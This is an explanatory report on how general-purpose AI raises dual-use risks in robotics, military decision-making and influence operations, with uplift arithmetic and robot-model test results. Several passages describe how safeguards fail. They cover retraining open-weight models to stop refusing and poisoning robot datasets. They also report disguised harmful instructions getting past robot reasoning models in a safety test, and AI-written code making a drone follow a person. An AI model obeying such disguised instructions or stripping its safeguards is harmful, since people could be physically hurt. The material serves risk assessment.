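# Dual-use risks of general-purpose AI in robotics, military decisions and influence operations, and how they are assessed before release

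## What is dual-use AI, and what does uplift mean?

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from large and varied collections of data and can do many different tasks, from drafting a letter to writing software or describing what a camera sees. Companies build them mainly for civilian customers, but the same abilities can also help an army, an armed group or a propaganda office, so many people call the models dual-use. Uses that bear directly on security include building and flying robots and drones, making military decisions, and running influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to change what a population believes, discusses or does. Uplift is the usual word for how much a model adds to what its user could do without it.

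### Models, agents and open weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (2nd ed., Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, distinguishes general-purpose AI from narrow AI, which does one job such as playing chess or ranking search results. Large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude are the familiar examples of general-purpose AI, but the report also includes image generators and robot-control models such as Gemini Robotics and OpenVLA. Developers don't write out a model's behaviour as rules, but run a training process that adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

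An AI agent is a model that uses tools and carries out a series of steps with little human direction. If a user asks how to get supplies to a town, a chatbot describes the options, while an agent can look up the maps, write and run a route-planning program, fix the errors and produce a schedule. An agent can therefore supply some of the labour a project needs, as well as some of the knowledge.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer cannot take such a model back or see what people do with it, and that a user with some skill can retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. They also note that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier is concentrated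 among well-resourced actors. However, one capable group can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else. Open models also have benefits, since outside researchers can inspect them and a hospital can run one without sending patient data anywhere.

### Two meanings of dual-use

The term "dual-use" dates from the 1990s, when the US Office of Technology Assessment applied it to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. It has since taken on two senses, according to Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the narrow sense, used in export control, a thing is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of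 the EU's 2021 regulation, gives this definition and includes software among the items. The broad sense covers anything with a good or harmless main purpose and a harmful second use that its makers did not intend. If a party uses a language model to flood an election with invented voters, that is dual use only in the broad sense, since no military is involved.

The choice of definition has legal consequences. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief, notes that the EU rules and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, exclude software that is generally available to the public. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers a model that anyone can download. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, instead included "dual-use" in its term for powerful general models, partly because of their potential for deception.

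Neither meaning determines whether a given use is wrong. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) collects cases from robotics and states explicitly that military use is not necessarily misuse. ROS, a civilian software toolkit for robots, now has a military branch. Both the US and the Chinese military reportedly use Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models. Ukrainian drone makers build attack drones on Betaflight, a free flight-control program, and the Islamic State has for years combined shop-bought drones with open-source software.

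Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as deliberately using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. By that definition, Ukraine misuses drones made by DJI, the leading commercial manufacturer, because DJI opposes any combat use of its products. Yet a country under invasion may lawfully defend itself with them. Judging a use by the maker's wishes, by the law or by the damage it does can therefore give different answers.

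AI capabilities often move from civilian to military use gradually, without a clear switch. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of robot swarms in disaster response, describes capabilities drifting between humanitarian, police, border and military settings, such as when a flood-mapping system later supports border surveillance.

### Why robots, decisions and influence belong together

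Boulanin and colleagues classify the security risks of civilian AI by cause (misuse, accidents or structural effects on society) and by where the harm occurs (in politics, computer networks or the physical world). Their political example is a fake recording that appeared online in the last days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when the media were supposed to stay silent about the campaign. In it, the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost, but whether the recording affected the result is still disputed. Their physical example is the commercial drone, whose software for navigating on its own and following a person works as well on a battlefield as in civilian use.

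Military decisions fit the scheme less neatly because the risks come mostly through structural effects. Open release of strong models could make states' military AI capabilities more equal, while restricting access could push states that feel left behind towards other destabilising moves. People who rely on AI for hard judgements may also lose the ability to make them. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, automation bias, which is the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny. They discuss it as a risk to human autonomy in general, but it could clearly affect a staff officer with two minutes to approve a target.

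Many ordinary goods are used in war; Toyota pick-ups, for example, were the Islamic State's favourite vehicle. The SIPRI paper gives three reasons to treat AI differently: it lowers the skill needed for some sophisticated operations, it lets a malicious actor work at a larger scale, and it may create new ways to do harm. The first two apply well to drones and propaganda. The third is less well supported in those areas, because the paper's example is an experiment in designing toxic molecules.

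These uses are also worth considering together for a practical reason. A developer who releases a model that is good at recognising images, planning and writing releases capabilities that all of them can draw on, and cannot easily remove the military value while keeping the civilian value. Coverage of the resulting risks is uneven, however. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, and include a separate section on influence and manipulation but none on robots or military decisions.

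Experts also worry more about political misuse than about physical attacks. In a SIPRI survey, a small group of about 15 people from government, universities, civil society and industry rated their concern from 0 to 5. Political misuse got the top score from 14 of 15 respondents, and physical attacks from 1 of 14. Eight of 15 thought generative AI had introduced new political threats, while only 3 of 11 thought it had introduced new physical ones. These responses predate the models of 2026 and reflect how worried the respondents were, not how much harm had occurred.

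### Uplift, baseline and expected harm

To estimate a risk, an analyst starts with a threat model, a description of who would cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. A threat model could begin with "A group of ten people without an engineer converts hobby drones to follow vehicles, and uses a language model to adapt the software." An analyst can estimate how difficult each of these steps is, which isn't possible with a claim as vague as "Terrorists could use AI with drones."

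Uplift is then the change in the chance that the plan works:

uplift = probability of success with AI − probability of success with the baseline

The baseline for comparison is whatever the actor would otherwise use. Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards, finds that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. Despite the name, uplift can be negative, for example when a confident wrong answer from an AI causes a project to fail that would have succeeded with a search engine.

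A probability says nothing yet about how much harm to expect. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply three quantities for each route to harm: the number of attempts in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. They do this once with AI and once without, and subtract. If AI changes only the probability, the result simplifies to:

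expected added harm = attempts × uplift × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an armed group makes 40 attempts a year to hit vehicles with converted drones, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. A new model raises the group's success rate from 10 per cent without AI to 15 per cent. The uplift is 5 percentage points, and the expected added harm is 40 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $400,000 a year. If the group could already download an older model that would have raised its success rate to 14 per cent, the same new model provides an uplift of only 1 point over that baseline, and the expected added harm falls to $80,000 a year.

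Uplift depends as much on the actor as on the baseline. The table shows the same exercise, again with invented numbers, for a novice population and a state at war.

| Actor | Attempts a year | Success: no AI | Success: older model | Success: new model | Damage per success | Added harm, against no AI | Added harm, against older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 1% | 3% | 4% | $50,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
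| Armed group | 40 | 10% | 14% | 15% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| State | 1,000 | 80% | 81% | 82% | $500,000 | $10,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

AI quadruples the novices' chances of success, but they still account for the least added damage compared with the no-AI baseline. The state was already likely to succeed, and its chances rise by only two points. Because it acts often and does a lot of damage each time, those two points add more damage than everything else in the column. An evaluator who tested only novices would have found the largest relative effect but missed most of the added harm.

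Assessments differ in the baseline they use to measure uplift. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a method paper on estimating misuse, starts from little or no use of AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes a developer that counts only help beyond other publicly available research or tools. The second approach is close to what *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), an early paper on open release, called marginal risk. It is appealing for release decisions because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equivalent. But it can hide increases that accumulate across releases. If five developers in turn each add one percentage point to the armed group's chances, each can truthfully report a small increase over the last model, even though the group's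 chances have risen from 10 per cent to 15. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about successive releases. An assessment is therefore incomplete unless it reports both the accumulated change from a no-AI baseline and the increase from the single release.

Some disputes between experts also seem to be about baselines. Boulanin and colleagues noticed that AI researchers tended to stress the new abilities a model gives an attacker, while specialists in a particular field compared its net effect with that of earlier technologies and were less impressed.

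The simplified formula has its own weakness because it holds the number of attempts and the damage per success fixed. If the model also saves the armed group in the earlier example enough work to raise its attempts from 40 to 60, expected damage rises from the no-AI baseline of $800,000 to $1.8 million. The added harm is then $1 million rather than $400,000, and a test of success rates alone would miss more than half of it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore separate a higher chance of success from a larger volume of attacks and from the ability to attack bigger or better-defended targets. Across nine scenarios, with attackers from amateurs to well-resourced states, they found no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Most of their estimates came from a language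 model playing the part of an expert, so this finding is only a reason to keep an open mind. In the one scenario that nine human experts also assessed, the experts disagreed far more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, so uplift in the strict sense may be the least uncertain term in the equation.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

What a model can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity) and what its safeguards let through are separate matters, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a campaign manager asks a model for 500 letters to newspapers from invented local residents. A capability test would check whether the letters would convince an editor. A propensity test would check whether the model bends facts to win an argument when nobody has told it to. A safeguard test would check whether the manager gets the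 letters at all, given the model's training to refuse, the filters on its output and the staff who close abusive accounts.

Which factors matter most depends on the use. For a group converting drones, they are capability and safeguards. A general who consults a model in a crisis is a legitimate customer asking a permitted question, so a filter against malicious users doesn't help, and the danger is in what the model tends to recommend. Safeguards offer little protection when a model's weights are open, so a cautious evaluator assumes that a determined user can reach its full capability. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's own service and potentially higher for one with open weights. Their values for this factor are illustrative guesses.

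### How these risks differ from weapons of mass destruction

Much of the thinking about uplift comes from work on biological and chemical weapons, where the fear is a single catastrophe caused by a terrorist or a novice, and almost any use is a crime. Robotics, military decisions and influence operations differ in several ways. Righetti and Boulanin observe that only a few well-resourced actors, such as states, can produce nuclear or biological weapons, while any motivated group can assemble a mobile weapon from open designs and off-the-shelf parts. The barrier to building such mobile weapons was already low before language models arrived, so the models have less room to dramatically change who can build them and more room to affect their quality and number.

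The harm is also often gradual. No single fake article ruins a country's public debate, and no single hurried approval of a target shows that commanders have stopped checking. Legal definitions of catastrophe do not cover this kind of damage. California's law on frontier AI, as Anterola and colleagues summarise it, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars in damage. An influence operation that makes a million people slightly more cynical meets neither condition, and there is no accepted unit for measuring its harm per success.

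Finally, states are often the main users of these tools, and much of what they do with them is lawful. An army may buy a self-steering drone or software that sorts intelligence reports, and a government may openly argue its case abroad. An estimate made with the expected-harm formula therefore has to state whose losses it counts, a choice that rarely comes up with nerve gas. If an army buys drones to destroy enemy fuel depots, the estimate could count all losses, including the depots, or only some, such as civilian deaths.

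## How do general-purpose models make robots easier to build and use?

A robot needs a body, sensors, and software that turns what the sensors detect into movement. Most robots still repeat a few preprogrammed movements or are operated by remote control, as Parada (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's launch post for a family of robot models. A trained person has to write and test new software before such a robot can do a new job. General-purpose models can reduce this work by controlling the robot directly or by helping a person program it. Free software, cheap parts and shared data lower the cost in both cases.

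### Models that control the robot

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. One of the best documented is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes images from up to four cameras, the current positions of the robot's joints, and a text such as "peel vegetables", and outputs a batch of 50 small movement commands (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a batch covers about one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before the model produces a new batch from fresh images, so it can react if a carrot rolls away.

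Physical Intelligence did not build the model from nothing. It started with Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 4 billion parameters that could already recognise objects and follow text, and added a smaller network of 860 million parameters to produce the movements. The training that followed was mostly imitation. People steer robots through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the commands. The model then receives the images and the instruction from a recording and has to predict which commands came next. A loss function scores each prediction, and in simple form it is:

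loss = −average of log P(recorded movements | recent images, joint positions, instruction)

P is the probability that the model assigned to what the person did. If the person picked up a mug by its handle and the model gave that movement a probability of 10 per cent, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If the model later gives the same movement 50 per cent, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss across all the recordings.

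Real movements vary continuously, so the smaller network optimises an approximation to this formula. It refines random numbers into a smooth motion in five steps. This avoids a problem with simpler methods, which tend to average the examples. If half the demonstrators reached around a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average movement would knock it over.

Models that learn by imitation also copy the flaws in their training recordings. Physical Intelligence therefore labelled its recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, so that an operator can later ask for fast work of quality 5 without mistakes. To test the labels, the company ranked its laundry recordings by quality and speed and trained separate models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent and on all of them. Adding poorer recordings could make the model worse without labels, but the model kept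 improving when the labels were included. This lets developers use clumsy and failed attempts they would otherwise discard, which matters because data is one of the biggest costs in robotics.

A large model reasons too slowly to give a robot a new command every 20 milliseconds, and a small, fast model easily loses track of a job that takes several minutes. Many humanoid robots therefore use two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). In Google DeepMind's version, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 breaks the job into steps, passes each step to the action model, and checks whether the step worked. The reasoning model can't be too slow either, because it has to time its decisions to events in the physical world (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). π0.7 divides the work in a similar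 way, with one model naming the next step, such as "open the fridge door", and another generating a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

### New tasks and new bodies

Older robot software usually worked for one task on one machine. Ai and colleagues report that the general-purpose model π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, it folded a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms in 80 per cent of attempts, although all its laundry recordings came from other, mostly much lighter robots. Ten human operators, with an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience, succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts when they first tried the task on the same arms. Ai and colleagues conclude that a developer can record skills on cheap, light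 robots and transfer them to powerful ones.

People can also teach the model in words. The researchers had no recordings of their robots putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, so a person talked π0.7 through it with instructions like "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained the planning model on those instructions, without recording any new movements, and the robot did the job alone about as well as it had with the person's help.

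Physical Intelligence chose these tasks and ran the tests itself. Ai and colleagues also concede that they can't be certain which tasks were new to the model, because the dataset is so large and varied.

Google DeepMind's earlier model, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, handled unfamiliar scenes much better than unfamiliar movements. Its product page gives a progress score for how much of a task the robot completed. The score was 0.83 in familiar conditions and 0.81 when the scene looked different, but only 0.54 when the task called for unfamiliar movements.

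Parada writes that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller model that runs on the robot's own computer, can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), reports that success rose with the amount of training data per task, from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on a robot called the SO101 and from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on another, the Dexmate. The previous version had reached only 6.7 and 33.3 per cent, respectively. Adaptation is now much faster, but the SO101 still failed almost half the time even with more training data.

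Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 智东西, success rates rose from the earlier model's 0 to 93 per cent for closing a toolbox, and from 29 to 75 per cent for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96 per cent success. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, adds that Google did not disclose how many attempts the trial included or how long it lasted, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the 96 per cent figure is.

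### Models that help a person program the robot

A drone or a wheeled robot often comes with software that handles balance and steering and accepts simple commands, such as "go to this point". A language model can write the program that combines these commands, so many robots don't need a model to control every movement.

A grower with no training in robotics might want a wheeled robot to drive along the rows of a greenhouse and photograph each plant. The grower gives a language model the manuals for the robot and the camera. The model finds the relevant commands, writes a program and explains how to install it. On the first run, the robot drives in circles. The grower describes this to the model, or an AI agent with access to the robot's computer reads the error log. The model suggests that one motor is wired backwards and changes a sign in the code. Without the model, the grower would have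 needed to take a course or get help from an internet forum or a friend who is an engineer.

When a movement is hard to express as a list of commands, a language model can instead write a scoring rule, such as one that gives a legged robot points for distance and deducts points for falls. A separate program then searches in a simulator for movements that score well. *Show-Harness* (2026), subtitled "Just a VLM Agent Can Play Robots", has a general vision-language model operate the robot as an agent. Developers also no longer need a special arrangement to get a planner made for robots. Google offers Gemini Robotics ER 2 through its ordinary developer platform, but limits the action models from the same launch to selected partners.

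Programming help from a language model is probably best suited to robots that mainly travel, look and carry, because tasks like folding a shirt are hard to write as a program. The model also can't feel a loose screw or smell a hot motor, so it depends on what the user notices and reports. A bad fix that would only produce an error message on a laptop may crash a drone. Only a controlled comparison can show how much a beginner gains overall.

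### Free software, cheap parts and shared data

Much of what a new robotics project needs is free. ROS, the open toolkit, connects sensors, motors and planning software, so a beginner doesn't have to write those connections. Even Physical Intelligence, a leading company, relies on free components. It used Gemma 3, included public robot datasets in its training data, and generated its pictures of the desired scene with BAGEL, an off-the-shelf image model.

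The largest of these datasets contain recordings that no small group could afford to make. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) lists Open X-Embodiment, which has about a million episodes (full records of one attempt at a task), and DROID, which has 92,000 collected by several institutions. Running a trained model also takes only modest computing hardware. A model with 5 billion parameters, the size of π0.7, takes up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card.

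Hardware costs vary much more. Righetti and Boulanin consider the falling price of commercial drones the main reason soldiers in Ukraine could convert so many of them, though 3D printing and open designs also helped. Humanoid robots had an average selling price as high as $200,000 in 2024, according to the Stanford review. A hobbyist can therefore start with a small drone or a tabletop arm, but could hardly afford a humanoid.

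### From open robotics to harm

Righetti and Boulanin describe several ways openness in robotics can threaten peace and security. The most direct is that someone builds a weapon from published work. Published work helps new actors, but also established armies, which can add camera-based navigation, automatic targeting or swarming to their existing weapons.

Civilian flight software may need little change to work in armed drones. Betaflight, which Ukrainian makers of attack drones use, reads a drone's motion sensors and adjusts its motors to keep it stable. This task is much the same whether the drone carries a camera or an explosive. Armed groups such as the Islamic State have used QGround, an open program for controlling drones, in attacks and to get around no-fly zones.

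Published work varies in how easily it can be misused. Someone can simply install a mature, well-documented program, but turning a theoretical paper on swarms into a working system would still take years of engineering. The risk also depends on the type of robot. A malicious person could do harm with an open-source surgical robot, but Righetti and Boulanin consider drone flight software riskier because it is more likely to be misused directly and because a mobile robot can do harm on a larger scale.

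They argue that open models are becoming more "misuse-ready" as they become able to work with many robot bodies and sensors. A group that copies ordinary robot software has to adapt it to its own motors, cameras and weights, which takes skill and time. A model trained on many different bodies needs less of this work, and the user may have to provide only some additional examples, or none. The shirt-folding result and the quick adaptation of Google's on-device model support this argument.

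Language models could have a similar effect on older work. Righetti and Boulanin note that even experts struggle to reuse code and data that lack tests and documentation. If a language model can explain the code and write the missing parts, reuse becomes easier. A researcher who judged a release safe because it was hard to use may then have to reconsider, even though the release itself hasn't changed.

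The evidence for these claims is uneven. The evidence on flight software comes from wars, but Righetti and Boulanin cite no case of misuse of general robot models, and the published tests of those models involve laundry, kitchens and toolboxes. Google's model card explicitly excludes the risks of mobile platforms from its evaluation. The tests of π0.7 and of Google's models don't show that skills which transfer between two pairs of arms will also transfer to a vehicle in rough country, though that is a reasonable guess.

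### Taking over other people's robots

An attacker may be able to hijack a robot instead of building one. Shared software increases this risk because a single flaw can expose every robot that runs it. Righetti and Boulanin report that most users of ROS and its industrial version admit they invest too little in cybersecurity. Righetti and Boulanin also note that unknown actors tried to insert a backdoor into XZ Utils, a small program distributed with Linux. An attacker could also add misleading recordings to a public dataset and corrupt the models trained on it.

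In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, RAND researchers Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, became available to control the world's robots. They count autonomous cars and drones as robots, and by that definition robots far outnumber the civilian and military staff of the US federal government. The threats they describe range from a criminal using a hijacked drone to stalk somebody to a state attacking the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, with robots carrying explosives to fuel tanks while driverless vehicles block the roads.

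Righetti and Boulanin think the danger grows as robots become easier to make, while Vermeer and colleagues link it to the number of capable robots that ordinary people already own. Vermeer and colleagues leave out robots that states build for war, so their paper has little about the battlefield. They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could deal with most of the problem if people applied them properly.

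Vermeer and colleagues worry most about a robot that combines high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to act without a network. In July 2026 Google DeepMind had these capabilities in separate products. Gemini Robotics 2 could make a humanoid walk and tie knots, while the on-device model ran without a connection but had trouble controlling robots with many joints. The RAND paper recommends that designers favour specialised robots. Companies are doing the opposite, and the product page for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises control of "any type of robot".

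A malicious user might also disguise a harmful instruction as a normal request. Google DeepMind released a test with hundreds of such prompts alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Both models reason about instructions. The on-device model card recommends pairing the action model with a reasoning model like these, so that the system can judge what an instruction means. Anyone who obtained the action model alone could leave out that check.

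### The case for openness

Righetti and Boulanin nevertheless think that closing robotics research indiscriminately would be very damaging. Open papers, software and teaching material let other scientists reproduce results, let students and poorer institutions take part, and speed up the development of reliable systems. Openness can also help with security. It gave the XZ attackers a way in, but it let an outside developer inspect the code and find the backdoor.

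Their argument is strongest for software that is already widespread. If Betaflight's maintainers took it down, armies would keep their copies and hobbyists would lose the updates. The argument is weaker for a new, polished package that lets a swarm search for and follow people, because few civilians would miss it and nobody has a copy yet.

Partial openness is possible between these cases. Righetti and Boulanin list options such as leaving out problematic details, releasing a work in stages, vetting users or publishing a version with fewer functions. To decide how much caution a work needs, they suggest a common tool, a grid that multiplies likelihood by severity, each scored from 1 to 3. Their own example is inconsistent about a score of 6, which is high risk in the grid but falls in both the medium and the high band in the explanation beneath it. A researcher is meant to "drastically reduce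 or avoid" a high risk but only to reduce a medium one, so it is unclear which response a score of 6 requires. Benefits are just as hard to score, and Righetti and Boulanin accept that a company, a university and the people who might be harmed will judge those benefits differently.

### What still limits robots

The most basic shortage is data. The Stanford review compares the million or so recorded episodes in the largest robot datasets with the 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, used to train one of Meta's Llama models. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since one episode contains many images and commands. But robot data is harder to collect, because somebody has to operate a robot to make each recording, whereas the text was already on the internet. Simulators produce data more cheaply, but they often miss the complications of the physical world, and developers need real recordings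 to calibrate them.

Reliability is a problem because errors multiply over a long job. If one failed step ruins the job, a robot that succeeds at each step 96 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step job only about 66 per cent of the time (0.96 to the tenth power). Planners that detect a failure and try again can improve on this, but only if the failure can be undone, as it usually can when the robot drops a bracket but not when it drops a glass.

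Hands also remain difficult to control. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the July success rates for a five-fingered hand: 92 per cent for unscrewing a light bulb, but 36 per cent for screwing one in, 44 per cent for tying a rubbish bag and 40 per cent for a ziplock bag. Robots with simple two-fingered grippers succeeded 74 to 90 per cent of the time on a different set of tasks. The product page for Gemini Robotics 2.5 promises "human-level dexterity", but according to 智东西, the new model still fails almost half the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

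These limits affect uses differently. A household robot needs good hands and has to be safe around children, while a flying drone needs no hands, and a cheap single-use drone can be worth using even if many fail. Batteries limit both kinds of robot. The Stanford review names short battery life and poor energy efficiency as major barriers for humanoids in the home, and a drone has to lift its battery along with its load.

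Communications matter most in war, where both sides jam radio signals and an operator who loses the link loses control of the robot. One remedy is a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Another is to put navigation or target recognition on board, so that the machine can continue by itself. Models that run on a robot's own computer make this easier, but an operator may be unable to call back a robot that works without a link.

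## How much do these models help people and armies field robots?

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a small controlled test of how much a language model helps beginners program a robot. Most other evidence comes from tests of models working alone, from the war in Ukraine and from companies' own claims.

### The robot dog experiment

Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team got a four-legged robot and one day to make it fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, then the company's best model, while the other had only the internet and its own knowledge. The teams started with the manufacturer's controller, then had to connect a laptop and steer the robot with their own program, and finally had to make it find and fetch the ball on its own.

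According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the team without it finished six. On the tasks that both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither robot fetched the ball by itself, though the Claude team's robot could find it, walk to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and had no connection by lunchtime, so the organisers gave it a hint. Once connected, that team wrote its steering program faster than the Claude team, which produced about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

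A difference of one task looks small. It would probably have been larger without the hint. The time saved may matter more, because a group that works twice as fast can make more attempts.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can save beginners hours on unfamiliar hardware, but it is too small to be more than weak evidence that a model halves the time. Team members worked together, so there was only one result with Claude and one without, and a single bad decision about a connection explains much of the gap. The participants also used Claude every day at work. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less familiar with AI, because those with Claude would need time to learn to use it and those without it would not miss it.

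Ten months later, in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same tasks to do alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 averaged under 10 minutes over three runs. Opus 4.1, working alone, had failed to connect to the robot.

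The new model still couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but knocked the ball about too roughly. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task. The manufacturer's software handled the walking, so none of the tasks tested whether a model can make a machine balance. But with a model's help, a beginner now has to do very little to connect to a finished robot and program it.

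### Language models in control

Programming a robot in advance is easier for a language model than directing it from moment to moment. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models direct a robot, separately from the fine control of movement. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on practical jobs. DIGITIMES reports that the researchers tried six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on a small wheeled robot, with tasks such as searching, planning a route and responding to people. The best models scored 40 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for humans.

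Newer models control robots better, but how well they do depends heavily on how they connect to the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models several levels of control over a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, mostly in simulation. When the models had to command the arm's movements directly, the best one, Claude Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. No model got the humanoid to stand up. Speed is part of the problem, because balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second and the models produced one every few seconds. The researchers paused the simulation between commands, so the models would have done worse in real time.

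Every language model succeeded far more often with the arm when it had a ready-made controller, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. All of them still did worse than the controller alone, because they overruled it when it was right. On three unfamiliar tasks that the controller could not do at all, the strongest language models improved on its results. A simple pointer for reading distances off the camera image also raised Mythos Preview's success in direct control from 6 to 32 per cent on a subset of the tasks. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do inside a robot system.

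Flying a drone is closer to a security use. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a test in which models write software to make a drone find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs divided the job into mapping the office, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. To pass a part, a model's code had to match software Andon Labs staff wrote with the help of coding agents.

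Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models tested. It passed four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but only three on average. Its maps were poor. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference software did, but it also mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it. Average performance trailed the best single runs by about six months. The average matters more to a rescue service, which needs a drone that works every time, while the best run may matter more to a user who can accept losing drones. The test used slow drones on one indoor floor, so it provides little evidence of how the models would perform in crowds, bad weather or open country.

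Models can be useful without solving the whole problem. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes a drone control station for which AI wrote all the code, but expresses doubt that AI was ready to write the underlying flight software, which can be a million lines long. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a cheap consumer drone that followed someone around a house, mostly without human help.

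The models don't always refuse dangerous work. In Google DeepMind's test of disguised harmful instructions, nearly one in five got past the company's robot-reasoning model. Current safeguards on chatbots and robot models can delay a determined user but can't reliably stop one.

Refusals also don't prevent accidents that result from harmless instructions, and a test of refusals would miss this danger. During Project Fetch, the Claude team told its robot to walk at a metre a second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. In tests by Berman and colleagues, one model caught a robot's leg in a rubbish bin and dragged the bin along for a couple of metres. Another headed for a glass door because its target was reflected in it.

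### Drones in Ukraine

The AI that has changed the war in Ukraine is mostly much narrower than a language model. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler, 2026), reports that Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of unmanned systems a year and that human pilots steer the great majority through a live video link. Many of these drones now carry software that recognises certain kinds of object, or that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has chosen if jamming cuts the link. This software can't hold a conversation, plan a mission or take on a new job.

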